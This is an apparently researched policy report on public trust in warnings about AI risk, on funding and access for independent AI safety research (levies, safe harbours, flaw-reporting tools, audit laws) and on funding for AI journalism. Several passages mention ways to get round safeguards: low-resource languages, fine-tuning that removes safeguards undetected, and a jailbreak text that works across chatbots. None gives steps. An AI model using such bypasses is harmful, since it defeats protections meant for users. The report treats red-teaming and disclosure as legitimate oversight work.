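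Politics affects ratings of AI scientists much less than ratings of climate scientists. Liberals rated AI scientists 0.28 points higher than conservatives did, averaged across all 13 qualities. The gap was 0.85 points for scientists in general and 1.32 for climate scientists, whom the survey covered in 2023. An independent researcher who warns about AI may therefore still get a hearing from both liberals and conservatives.

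### Does the speaker change people's minds?

People may say they trust scientists more and still react to a claim the same way whoever makes it. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) tested this with 2,142 Americans. They randomly assigned people to read a text saying that AI helps the environment or one saying that it harms it, and attributed each text to a scientist or a news outlet. A control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

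The control group averaged 8.5. The table shows how far each text moved people from there:

| | From a scientist | From a news outlet |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps the environment | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI harms the environment | −28.4 | −30.4 |

People's responses depended heavily on what the text claimed and hardly at all on who claimed it. Brodeur and colleagues found that the source made a statistically significant difference to only one outcome, how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge, and that could easily be chance given how many outcomes they measured.

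This is weaker evidence about AI companies than it looks. The news outlet was reporting what scientists had found, so in a sense every reader heard from a scientist. No version came from a company, and it would be more surprising if people reacted the same way to Sam Altman as to a professor. Brodeur and colleagues do cite an earlier experiment on home heating that compared four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness, and it also found no effect. But people may pay more attention to the source when the claim is about human extinction, which they can't check, than when it is about heating.

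An experiment by Zhang (2026) comes much closer to testing whom the public believes about AI risk. In *Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, Zhang showed 635 Chinese adults a mock post from the social network Weibo about a risk from AI. The post was attributed to one of six sources: an AI, scientists, the government, AI companies, traditional media or popular science influencers. Half the posts described a visible risk and half an invisible one. Participants had to look at the post for 40 seconds. They rated their trust in AI and in science before and after seeing it, as well as how credible the information was and how much they feared AI.

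Zhang released the data in June 2026 without any results, so the experiment doesn't yet show whether a warning works less well when it comes from an AI company. With only about 106 participants per source, it may also be too small to detect modest differences. By the usual standards (a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect), the difference between two sources would have to be nearly 0.4 standard deviations, or about half a point on a seven-point scale if the standard deviation is 1.3 points.

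Trust in scientists doesn't necessarily make people more worried. *How can social trust systems reduce the public's AI risk perception?* (2025) analysed a 2023 Chinese survey and found that people who trusted scientists and the government saw less risk in AI, and that the link was stronger for scientists. People who trusted engineers, or their own friends and family, tended to see more risk. These are correlations, and calm people may simply be more trusting. Still, the public may find trusted scientists reassuring, which matters to anyone hoping they will raise alarm.

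### Which messages work

If the source matters less than the claim, companies and their critics should care a lot about which claims persuade people. Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans on 20–21 October 2025. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four randomly chosen messages and asked which was the most compelling and which the least.

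Trippenbach and colleagues studied what would make people sign a petition or contact a politician, which is different from what they believe. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. But participants had to rank messages against one another, so something had to come last even if every message was persuasive. The study also tested only three messages per theme, so one odd sentence about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health.

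People can come to believe in existential risk if they listen for long enough. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the audience's median estimate of the risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% after a book talk at Harvard. Those who knew least about the subject beforehand changed their estimates most. But people who attend a talk on AI and extinction are not typical of the public, as their initial estimate of 50% shows, and the study had no control group.

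The research firm Engagious came closest to testing the companies' leaders as messengers. In July and August 2026 it held two rounds of focus groups with liberal and conservative men and women, who reacted as they listened to a script about AI risk. The first script cited the worries of Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports that liberals found this fairly convincing but conservatives didn't. For the second round, Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the Hugging Face attack, which most participants had never heard of. Many were horrified, and warnings about catastrophic risk no longer sounded like fearmongering to them.

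Focus groups are small, and Engagious reports impressions rather than scores. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, such as dropping the claim that AI makes people dumber and acknowledging that the danger sounds like science fiction. So we can't be sure that the Hugging Face story made the difference. That is plausible, though, because people can judge an event for themselves, while accepting an executive's opinion means trusting someone they may dislike.

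Participants in the first round also supported six specific policies, such as a compulsory "kill switch" and incident reporting, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. If that is true of the wider public, neither companies nor their critics need to win the argument about extinction to build support for regulation.

Some people also doubt optimistic messages about AI. Engagious tested a script that promised great advances in health, food and prosperity, and participants didn't believe many of the claims. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* reports that 32% of American voters agreed and 31% disagreed with the investor Marc Andreessen's statement that AI may be the best thing our civilisation has ever created.

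### Why Coxon reached so many more people

A persuasive message still needs an audience, and some warnings get a vastly bigger one than others. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic with earlier departures over safety:

| Who left | Position | When | Views of the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Pioneer of deep learning at Google | May 2023 | No comparable count |
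| Jan Leike | Senior safety researcher at OpenAI | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Mrinank Sharma | Head of safeguards research at Anthropic | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Jacob Coxon | Researcher, four months at Anthropic | September 2026 | More than 100 million within days |

Coxon was the least distinguished of these speakers, yet he had about 16 times Leike's audience and 100 times Sharma's, which suggests that people don't listen mainly to the most distinguished speaker. Lichtenberg attributes this to timing. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was five months old and most people found AI astonishing, while by September 2026 Americans were angry about data centres and electricity bills.

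Opposition to data centres did rise just before Coxon's post. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% in February and March to 61% in June and July. But other opinions in the same survey hardly changed. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country went from 42% to 39%, and the share who thought the government had done too little to regulate it went from 65% to 68%. Neither change was statistically significant.

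Gradually growing hostility also can't explain why Leike got six times as many views as Sharma did almost two years later. Their statements may explain the difference better. Leike accused OpenAI of putting "shiny products" ahead of safety, while co-founder Ilya Sutskever was also leaving. Sharma's letter was vaguer and only partly about AI.

The Hugging Face attack seems a better explanation for Coxon's timing than data centres. It had made the danger more concrete only weeks earlier, as it did for the focus groups. Coxon also had support that the others lacked. Besides Hubinger and Marks, Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, backed him publicly and called his account "broadly accurate". Within about two days, Senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell".

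Some of the difference may be luck. Lichtenberg describes what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, so more of them repeat it. Social media posts can spread in a similar way. Suppose 100,000 people initially see a post, and each viewer's sharing brings in an average of *r* new viewers, where *r* is less than 1. The total audience is then 100,000 / (1 − *r*). If *r* is 0.9, the post reaches 1 million people, about as many as Sharma's. If *r* is 0.999, it reaches 100 million. Under these made-up assumptions, Coxon's post would reach a hundred times as many viewers if people were only 11% more inclined to share it.

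Timing probably explains the difference better than the speaker's standing does, but four resignations are too few to separate the effect of timing from the effects of content, endorsements and luck. Several researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic posted warnings in the same week as Coxon, so comparing how many people saw each warning would be a better way to measure the effect of the speaker.

Reaching people does not always persuade them. In a Quinnipiac poll taken after Coxon's 100 million views, the Hugging Face attack and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, 53% of Americans said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. The pollsters described this as little changed since March.

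### Why distrust doesn't mean the warnings fail

Many Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies but share a fear that some of those leaders express. In the September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders, and 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. At least 47% of Americans (74 + 73 − 100) must therefore hold both views.

Trusting a person is different from believing a particular claim they make. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026) asked Americans about the leaders of major AI companies. Someone could answer "not at all" and still think those leaders are right about the risk of extinction. If a carmaker with a terrible reputation says its brakes may fail, customers will probably believe it, because companies rarely invent faults in their own products. Customers might be much less willing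 to believe the company when it says it has fixed the brakes.

Distrust can even make a warning more effective, because a person who thinks that AI is dangerous and that its makers are irresponsible has two reasons to want regulation. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9% were opposed. By the same arithmetic as before, at least 60% of Americans both distrust the companies' leaders and want these standards.

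Warnings can also reach people through someone they do trust. A voter who ignores everything Altman says may hear the same warning from a senator, a newspaper or a friend, without knowing where it came from. Polls about trust in chief executives would not measure this influence.

None of this shows that the companies caused the public's worry. Trippenbach and colleagues cite several polls from 2023 onwards in which about 60% of people were already concerned about losing control of AI, and decades of science fiction had made the idea familiar. The public also hasn't simply adopted the companies' priorities. In September, 52% were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, and 33% about AI agents doing harm by themselves.

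The public also favors slowing AI development more than most of the industry does. Quinnipiac found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. In October, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, while 27% thought the speed was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

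Low trust in AI companies may undermine their proposed remedies more than their warnings. The day before Quinnipiac published its results, President Trump announced that technology executives had agreed to voluntary measures, including outside assessments of their models, instead of new federal rules. People who believe AI is dangerous but don't trust its makers are unlikely to find voluntary promises reassuring.

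## How can research on AI risk be funded and given access without company control?

AI companies' voluntary promises are easier to believe when outsiders can check them. Those outsiders need an income that no company can cut off, permission to test the models, and enough computing power and data to test them properly. Funding alone isn't enough, because a company can still close the account of a researcher who has a public grant.

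### Who pays, and who can stop paying

Governments can give grants to universities or hire researchers directly, as Britain does at its AI Security Institute. Other academics usually judge the grant applications. Ministers rarely choose individual projects, but they decide how much money there is and what it is for, and the next government can change both.

Governments also struggle to hire people who understand the technology. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces a complaint about this from the independent experts who led the drafting of the safety rules in the EU's code of practice for AI companies. They wanted the European AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, to expand its safety unit to 100 people and its whole AI Act team to 200. They cited the British institute as a good example because it sent recruiters to California,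 paid technical staff much more than government usually does, and hired people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Hiring from AI companies is a good way to get skilled staff, but it gives a public body some of the career ties that people criticise at METR.

Foundations can decide faster than governments and support unpopular subjects, but a few wealthy people may end up choosing what gets studied, which is already a worry with Coefficient Giving. A newer fund, Humanity AI, pools money from ten foundations, including MacArthur, Ford and Mozilla. Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good* (2026) reports $8 million in first grants and plans for a $10 million open call. It lists nine organisations that received $500,000 each. The $8 million probably also includes $3 million for AI Civics, a programme of community meetings in public libraries, which would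 leave $500,000 unexplained.

Humanity AI's recipients include the AI Now Institute, the Center for Democracy and Technology, and groups concerned with workers' rights. The fund therefore focuses more on present harms than most AI safety donors do. Only some of the money will pay for research. One recipient, the Partnership on AI, brings companies together with academics and campaigners, so a group funded by an independent foundation can still have company ties.

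Small donors can also protect a researcher, because no single donor can threaten the researcher's job. If 1,250 people each give $10 a month, they can pay one researcher $150,000 a year. In practice, small donors usually give to a pooled fund, whose managers choose the recipients and may belong to the same circles as the applicants. *The case for independent AI safety funding*, an appeal from one such fund, argues that companies prefer research that suits their own strengths and that outsiders find it easier to dissent. The fund benefits if people believe this. It also lists among its successes that some past grantees went on to work with or for the major labs, so independent money can still lead to career ties with the companies.

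Companies can also pay for outside research through a board they don't control. In 2023 their industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, announced $10 million for an AI Safety Fund. According to the same appeal, the fund concentrated on tests for dangerous capabilities and on red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its faults. These subjects are useful, but the companies already favoured them. An independent board can stop companies from choosing the recipients, but the research would still depend on their continued donations unless they gave a large endowment that they could never take back.

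The last option is a levy, a compulsory charge that companies would pay whether or not they liked the research.

| Source of money | Who chooses the recipients | Who can withdraw it | An idea of the scale | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | Expert reviewers or officials | Ministers and legislators | 200 staff proposed for the EU's AI Act team | Political pressure, slow hiring |
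| Foundations | Foundation staff and trustees | The foundations | $18 million from Humanity AI; over $205 million from Coefficient Giving since 2024 | A few donors set the priorities |
| Small or pooled donations | Fund managers | Each donor, but only a little | 1,250 people giving $10 a month for one researcher | Unsteady income, managers too close to applicants |
| Company money through a board | The board | Companies, unless they give an endowment | $10 million announced for the AI Safety Fund | Companies stop giving, or limit the subject |
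| Compulsory levy | A board set up by law | Legislators | None yet | Repeal, or political control of the board |

Companies' spending on safety research is hard to measure because the same staff and computers often serve both safety and product development. But companies clearly have far more resources than independent funders. Anthropic's share sale raised about 4,500 times as much as Humanity AI's $18 million, though Anthropic will spend that money on much more than research. Pay is a fairer comparison, and the largest pay packages for a single AI researcher are worth more than ten times Humanity AI's entire grant budget.

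### What a levy would raise

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes a tax on AI revenue among its options. Revenue is a better basis than profit because OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI aren't profitable and so pay no US federal corporate income tax. But American politicians who want to tax AI mostly have other plans for the money. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would spend it on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. Senator Mark Kelly's proposed fund is for workers (*Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, Roll Call, 2026). Researchers would have to compete with these causes, which more voters care about.

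A very small tax would be enough to fund the research. In an invented example, five frontier companies have annual AI revenues of $40 billion, $30 billion, $20 billion, $8 billion and $2 billion. Each pays 0.1% of its AI revenue above $1 billion, an exemption that protects smaller developers. The tax then applies to $95 billion and raises $95 million a year, of which the largest company pays $39 million. If companies passed on the whole cost, a $20 monthly subscription would go up by two cents.

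Each year, that would be more than five times Humanity AI's $18 million. It would be about 0.13% of the $75 billion in federal tax breaks that, according to Ramzanali, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received in 2025.

AI revenue would be the hardest part to define. Nearly all of Anthropic's revenue comes from AI, but Google puts AI into its search engine, phones and office software, and could argue that customers were paying for something else. The law would need a formula for how much of this income counts as AI revenue, and companies would lobby over it.

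The tax authority should collect the research levy, so that the people who award grants never have to ask a company for anything. The law should also release the money automatically. AI auditors on California's new register pay fees into a special fund, but according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state can spend those fees only "upon appropriation by the Legislature". If the research levy had the same condition, politicians could freeze the money after an embarrassing report.

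A board would then choose the recipients. To keep it independent of AI companies, the law could copy the rules for the EU's scientific panel on AI. Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office* reports that panel members can't work for a provider or have a contract with one during their term, and that the EU publishes their declarations of interest. Board members shouldn't own shares in the companies either.

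The EU panel is a worse model for keeping ministers out. Its members serve two-year terms that the Commission can renew, which gives them some reason to please it. Single six-year terms would be safer for the fund's board, with scientific academies, universities, consumer groups and the legislature each appointing some members. Ministers could help write the fund's purpose into law, but they couldn't approve or cancel a grant. The board would set aside the full cost of each project at the start, and researchers would own their results and decide when to publish them.

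If a researcher on such a grant found that a popular chatbot made lonely people more dependent on it, the company couldn't retaliate by withholding its levy, and a minister who wanted the company to build a data centre couldn't stop the research. Both could still campaign to abolish the levy, but they would have to do so publicly.

The fund would grow with the industry, so the board would still have a slight interest in the companies' success. An accident that drove away customers would also cut the research budget just when there was most to investigate. A reserve equal to a year's spending would help cover that shortfall.

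### Permission to test

AI companies' terms of service generally forbid attempts to get dangerous or offensive output from a model, but researchers have to make such attempts to test whether the safeguards work. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or a chance to appeal. A ban can also ruin a researcher's other projects if they use the same model. According to the paper, some researchers may therefore choose milder tests than the danger justifies. This claim comes from informal discussions among people in the field, so it doesn't show how often researchers do this.

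Researchers have asked AI companies for two kinds of safe harbour to protect people who test their systems in good faith. In a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to sue researchers who follow its rules for disclosing faults, and in a technical one, it promises not to suspend their accounts.

The technical promise is harder to keep, because a researcher's prompts can look exactly like a criminal's. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or nonprofits could vouch for researchers by checking their projects and registering their accounts. If the company's filters later flagged a registered account, the company would know it belonged to a researcher. Alternatively, the company could suspend accounts as usual but give researchers a proper way to appeal. Companies already had programmes that gave selected researchers access, but people who knew OpenAI employees seemed to have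 a better chance of getting in.

In June 2024, Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre made the case to the US government in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, pointing out that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but had not done the same for AI safety research. The Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. But HackerOne's chief legal officer told CyberScoop (*HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, 2026) that this doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research. For example, someone who shows that a chatbot gives racist advice may not have found a security flaw.

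The clearest progress since then is a voluntary scheme, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced in January by HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding software flaws. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers, and to support them if somebody else does. These promises cover much of the legal half of the 2024 proposal, but it is less clear that they protect researchers from losing their accounts.

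CyberScoop found that OpenAI and Anthropic kept tighter control over outside testing. OpenAI chooses its network of testers from applicants and commissions their work, sometimes for only five to ten hours a year. Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities but wants to coordinate the timing. Its policy covers people whose sole purpose is to find a reportable vulnerability, so it would suit a security expert much better than a psychologist studying loneliness.

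### Telling the right people about a flaw

Someone who finds a fault also has to know where to report it. A student who discovers text that bypasses the safeguards on five companies' chatbots, for example, would have to find and fill in several different forms, because a company that receives a report may not warn its competitors.

In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems run by AI companies, security organisations and public databases of AI incidents. One OpenAI form had seven fields, while the form from MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, had 53. Most systems didn't let people report anonymously. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers published the reports they received or shared them with competitors. Many researchers didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had reporting channels.

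This work builds on a 2025 proposal by Longpre and others for better reporting of AI flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommended a similar system, with coordination centres that would pass each report to everyone it concerned. Meta, for example, could subscribe to every report tagged with the name of its Llama model.

FLARE-AI is a tool for reporting faults in AI systems. A person answers at least six questions, and the tool writes a standard report and sends it to the companies, agencies and databases the person selects. Longpre and colleagues designed it after consulting 49 experts from 32 organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google took part, and one of the authors works at Google. Involving the companies makes sense because their staff need to be able to read the reports, but each company still decides whether to fix a fault. The tool was at the demonstration stage in June,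 and nobody had yet measured whether it led to more reports or faster repairs.

### Computing power and records of use

Few universities can afford to train several versions of a large model to find out what causes a fault. Governments can help by paying for shared computing centres and letting scientists decide who uses them, as they do with large telescopes. The United States began a pilot of this kind, the National AI Research Resource, in 2024. Companies including Nvidia and Microsoft donated part of the computing, so the pilot still depended partly on their goodwill.

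Researchers with enough computing power can study the internal workings of open-weight models. They can't do this with the best models from OpenAI or Anthropic, which the companies keep on their own machines, unless the company cooperates or the researchers have a legal right of access.

Records of how people use a model are harder still to get. Volunteers can download their own conversations and give them to a researcher without the company's help, but people who volunteer their private chats are probably not typical users. A company could instead run the researcher's analysis and return only summary figures, such as the share of users who talk to the chatbot for more than three hours a day. That protects privacy, but the researcher has to trust the company's calculation. An outside body with access to the original records could check a sample.

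The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest social media platforms to give approved researchers data for studying serious risks to society. A similar duty for chatbot companies would let researchers investigate questions that a company did not want to answer.

Access to records also depends on developers keeping them. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that American state laws require AI developers to report safety incidents, but don't specify what investigation must follow or what evidence the developer must keep.

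### What European law provides

The European Commission has much stronger rights of access than any academic. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model to check that the provider is obeying the law or to investigate serious risks. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Commission can appoint independent experts and ask for access to the model, including its source code. A regulation that took effect on 10 August 2026 covers how providers must give access, how the Commission selects experts and how it protects confidential information, according to the European Commission's *Conduct of Evaluations and Proceedings* (2026).

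These experts don't need the company's permission, so they are in a better position than METR. But they work on the Commission's behalf, according to the text on EUR-Lex. A professor who suspects a problem can't use Article 92 to demand access and has to persuade the Commission to act.

The EU's code of practice also requires independent external evaluation, but only from companies that sign it, because the code is a voluntary way of complying with the AI Act. *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the final version kept this requirement despite discussions about removing it.

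According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company doesn't need an outside evaluator if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find anyone suitably qualified. The second exemption is understandable, but it means that a company that would rather avoid outside testing has no reason to help train more evaluators.

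### What California and Illinois provide

In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing. SB 813 sets up official recognition for "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a public register of auditors. The text of SB 813 (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) states that no company has to undergo an audit to develop or run an AI system, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the law's author, also describes it as voluntary. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) nevertheless calls the two laws "audit requirements".

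Neither law will have much effect soon. The state has until January 2028 to decide what makes an organisation qualified. The register must open by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors can do audits that show compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

SB 813 allows the company under assessment to pay its assessor at normal market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a good report, but an assessor could still go easy on a company in the hope of getting the same job next year, which is the problem Karpf sees in Enron's auditor.

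California also weakened a rule on auditors taking jobs with companies they audit. An earlier version of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company within 12 months of auditing it, according to CalMatters' record. The final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only during the audit, so they could ask the company for work as soon as the audit ends. A more general ban on conflicts of interest might cover some of these cases, but it would be harder to enforce than a fixed waiting period.

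The legislature made SB 813 stronger. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes an early version that would have given certified companies immunity from civil lawsuits over harm their AI caused. Companies would have had a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit but doesn't have to treat it as proof that the company behaved well.

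OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it didn't want separate California standards. OpenAI's support is weak evidence that it wants strict oversight, since a voluntary system would place little burden on it. However, it also asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements.

Illinois went further in July, when Governor JB Pritzker signed a law requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year, as StateScoop reports. Developers may still be able to choose their auditors.

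### Do outsiders have the skill?

A representative of the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators that the auditing law was premature because no objective standards existed for judging whether an AI auditor was any good, according to Citizen Portal's summary of the hearing. The objection is reasonable, though the Chamber represents businesses that would rather avoid new rules. Cotra, who works at METR, has a similar worry.

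Outsiders have a good record of finding specific faults. Longpre and colleagues list dozens of examples in their 2024 paper. Researchers found that safeguards could fail when people used languages with little training data. They also found ways to remove a model's safeguards by training it further through the company's own service, without the company being able to detect it. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI and Anthropic said government researchers found many previously unknown weaknesses in their models.

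Judging whether a company's overall risk is acceptable is much harder, and insiders have no settled method for it either. That calls for modesty about what an audit proves, but it doesn't justify leaving the judgement to the company. The British institute's success in hiring from the companies suggests that better pay can fix much of the shortage of skilled people.

### Could access leak dangerous information?

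A researcher who finds a way to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon could do harm by publishing the method. A database of unrepaired faults would also attract hackers. FLARE-AI reduces that risk by not storing reports. It also directs people who find images of child abuse to the proper authorities, because possessing the images can itself be a crime.

For other faults, software security offers a sensible routine. The researcher tells the company privately, the company gets a fixed period to repair the fault, and the researcher then publishes. Without a fixed period, a company could delay publication forever by saying it needed more time. Some AI faults may take much longer to repair than an ordinary software bug, so the researcher might have to publish that the problem exists but keep secret how to trigger it.

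More sensitive access needs more protection. SB 813 lets recognised organisations remove trade secrets and security details from their reports to the state. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. This is better than letting the company make the cuts, because a regulator could later check whether the cuts were justified. These measures can't rule out leaks, but most useful tests of released models don't involve company secrets.

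### Would public money bring political pressure?

Government funding is an alternative to company money, but it can be withdrawn. In April 2025 the US National Science Foundation began cancelling grants that no longer matched its priorities, including grants for research on misinformation. CyberScoop describes the Trump administration as showing little interest in AI safety. A researcher who relied entirely on an annual federal grant would have good reason to worry about losing that income.

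An automatic levy would protect research funding better than an annual budget, but several sources of money would probably help more. Say a research group gets equal shares of its income from a levy, a foundation and small donors, and each source has a 20% chance of stopping in a given year. If these risks are unrelated, the group has a 0.8% chance of losing all its income that year, compared with 20% if it relied on one source. It also has a 49% chance of losing at least one source, so it would spend more time raising money and should keep some savings.

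In practice, the risks of losing different funders are often related, since a government that attacked AI research might also frighten foundations. Support from more than one country would help.

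## How can independent journalists and commentators reach more people?

Even a securely funded three-year study of whether chatbots make people lonely would reach most people only through journalists or YouTubers. Several charities now pay for journalism about AI, and one funder of that journalism also pays people to make videos about AI's dangers. Paying for reporting is different from paying for a message, but the two can be hard to tell apart in practice.

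### Grants for reporting

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, offered grants of $1,000 to $20,000 for individual stories in 2026. Creative Writing News' *The Tarbell AI Reporting Grants* says that freelancers and staff reporters can both apply, and that a panel of experienced journalists judges pitches. The panel considers how much a story would help the public understand AI, how many people it would reach, and whether the applicant has done similar work. Tarbell wants the stories to appear in "established outlets", according to CASW's *Tarbell Grants for AI Journalism*. Publishing there gets the stories more readers, but the grants do little for a critic whose only outlet is a small newsletter.

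Tarbell also trains journalists for three months, then places them in newsrooms such as CBS News and Time for nine months. Tarbell pays their salaries, which Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists as $75,000 to $135,000.

In October 2026 Tarbell announced a much larger programme, which will give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) reports that the first $250,000 went to a team at NPR that covers power and influence, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a new show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Most grants will be between $50,000 and $500,000 (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027*), so $10 million would pay for 20 to 200 of them. Newton was also on the panel for Tarbell's smaller grants. There is no sign that this helped his show, but it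 would be better if people who judge a funder's grants couldn't receive its money.

The Pulitzer Center, another nonprofit that funds reporting, focuses on present harms. Its *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows* introduces nine journalists from countries including Jordan, Malawi and India, who will investigate data centres, surveillance and governments' use of AI. The first four groups of fellows reported from 29 countries, according to the center's *AI Accountability Network*. The center also gives smaller grants that cover reporting costs but not salaries, and usually answers applicants within two weeks, according to the listing *AI Reporting Grants*.

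Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar, funds American journalists who investigate technology's effects on workers, communities and democratic institutions. Granted's *Omidyar Network Tech Journalism Fund for In-Depth AI and Emerging Technology Reporting* puts the grants at $5,000 to $25,000.

The Institute for Nonprofit News standard, which Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* reproduces, is a good benchmark for all of these. Under this standard, an outlet keeps full authority over what it publishes, and donors have no right to review it. Tarbell promises the same, names donors who give more than $10,000, and asks newsrooms to disclose its support.

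### Grants for a message

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, funds people who make videos, podcasts and newsletters through its *Digital Media Accelerator*. There is no standard amount of funding. The institute prefers creators who already have a following, and is especially keen on those who will cover AI safety regularly. Creators must disclose the institute's support in a way that suits their platform.

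In September 2026 the institute said it was prioritizing three themes: the industry's "race-to-replace" and how to change course, emerging risks and harms, and the possibility of losing control of advanced AI. A creator who spent a month studying loss of control and decided it was very unlikely would have trouble getting a second grant. A reporter with a Tarbell grant could publish the same conclusion and, at least in theory, apply again.

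| Programme | Sum | Who receives it | Control and disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarbell reporting grants | $1,000–$20,000 | Journalists chosen by a panel | Reporters decide what to write |
| Tarbell institutional grants | $50,000–$500,000, occasionally millions | Newsrooms, new ventures and series | Newsrooms decide, and Tarbell asks them to disclose the money |
| Pulitzer Center fellowships | Up to $25,000 over ten months | Nine journalists in 2026–27 | Fellows write up their methods and plan how to reach the people affected |
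| Omidyar Network fund | $5,000–$25,000 | Journalists based in the United States | – |
| Future of Life Institute accelerator | No standard sum | Creators, preferably with a following | The institute names themes, and creators must disclose its support |

There is nothing wrong with paying for advocacy. Campaigners have always paid for leaflets, and the institute is open about what it wants. Paid advocacy becomes a problem when viewers mistake an advocate for a reporter, which is easy on YouTube, where either may be one person talking to a camera.

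Journalism funders also have their own views on AI. In announcing its new fellows, the Pulitzer Center accuses big technology companies of "capturing media through grantmaking" and pushing "extinction narratives". A reporter who believes AI poses an existential risk might reasonably expect Tarbell to be more receptive. Its priorities include investigations of frontier companies, but also AI's "transformative potential" and its effects on jobs.

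One of the Pulitzer Center's smaller programmes gives up to $20,000 to teams in South and Southeast Asia that combine journalists with campaigners or academics. According to *Grant Will Fund Teams Working Together To Examine AI's Impact on Communities* (2026), applicants must explain how they will "move the needle" in holding governments and businesses accountable, and need the center's approval for any substantial change to a project's scope. The findings are not decided in advance, but the programme's purpose is fairly close to a campaign's.

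### What industry pays for

OpenAI also funds journalism. It is adding $5 million in cash and $5 million in product credits to a programme of AI fellowships for newsrooms, according to Abu-Fadel's *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships* (2026). In July it promised another $5 million in cash and $3 million in credits to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. Together, the two pledges include as much cash as Tarbell's whole new programme. An OpenAI executive said in Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) that the company was committed to such partnerships "because they demonstrate that the technology can benefit society". The funding is therefore meant to promote a favourable view of AI, even if no reporter has to repeat it. A newsroom that relies on OpenAI's credits could also lose them if it annoys the company, much as METR could lose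 its free tokens.

OpenAI went further by buying the talk show TBPN. Chris Lehane, an OpenAI executive, told Semafor that the agreement includes a commitment to editorial independence, and that the show would be more effective if people recognised it as independent. He is probably right about the second point. But the promise comes from the owner, and we'll learn more about whether OpenAI will keep it when the hosts first have a damaging story about the company.

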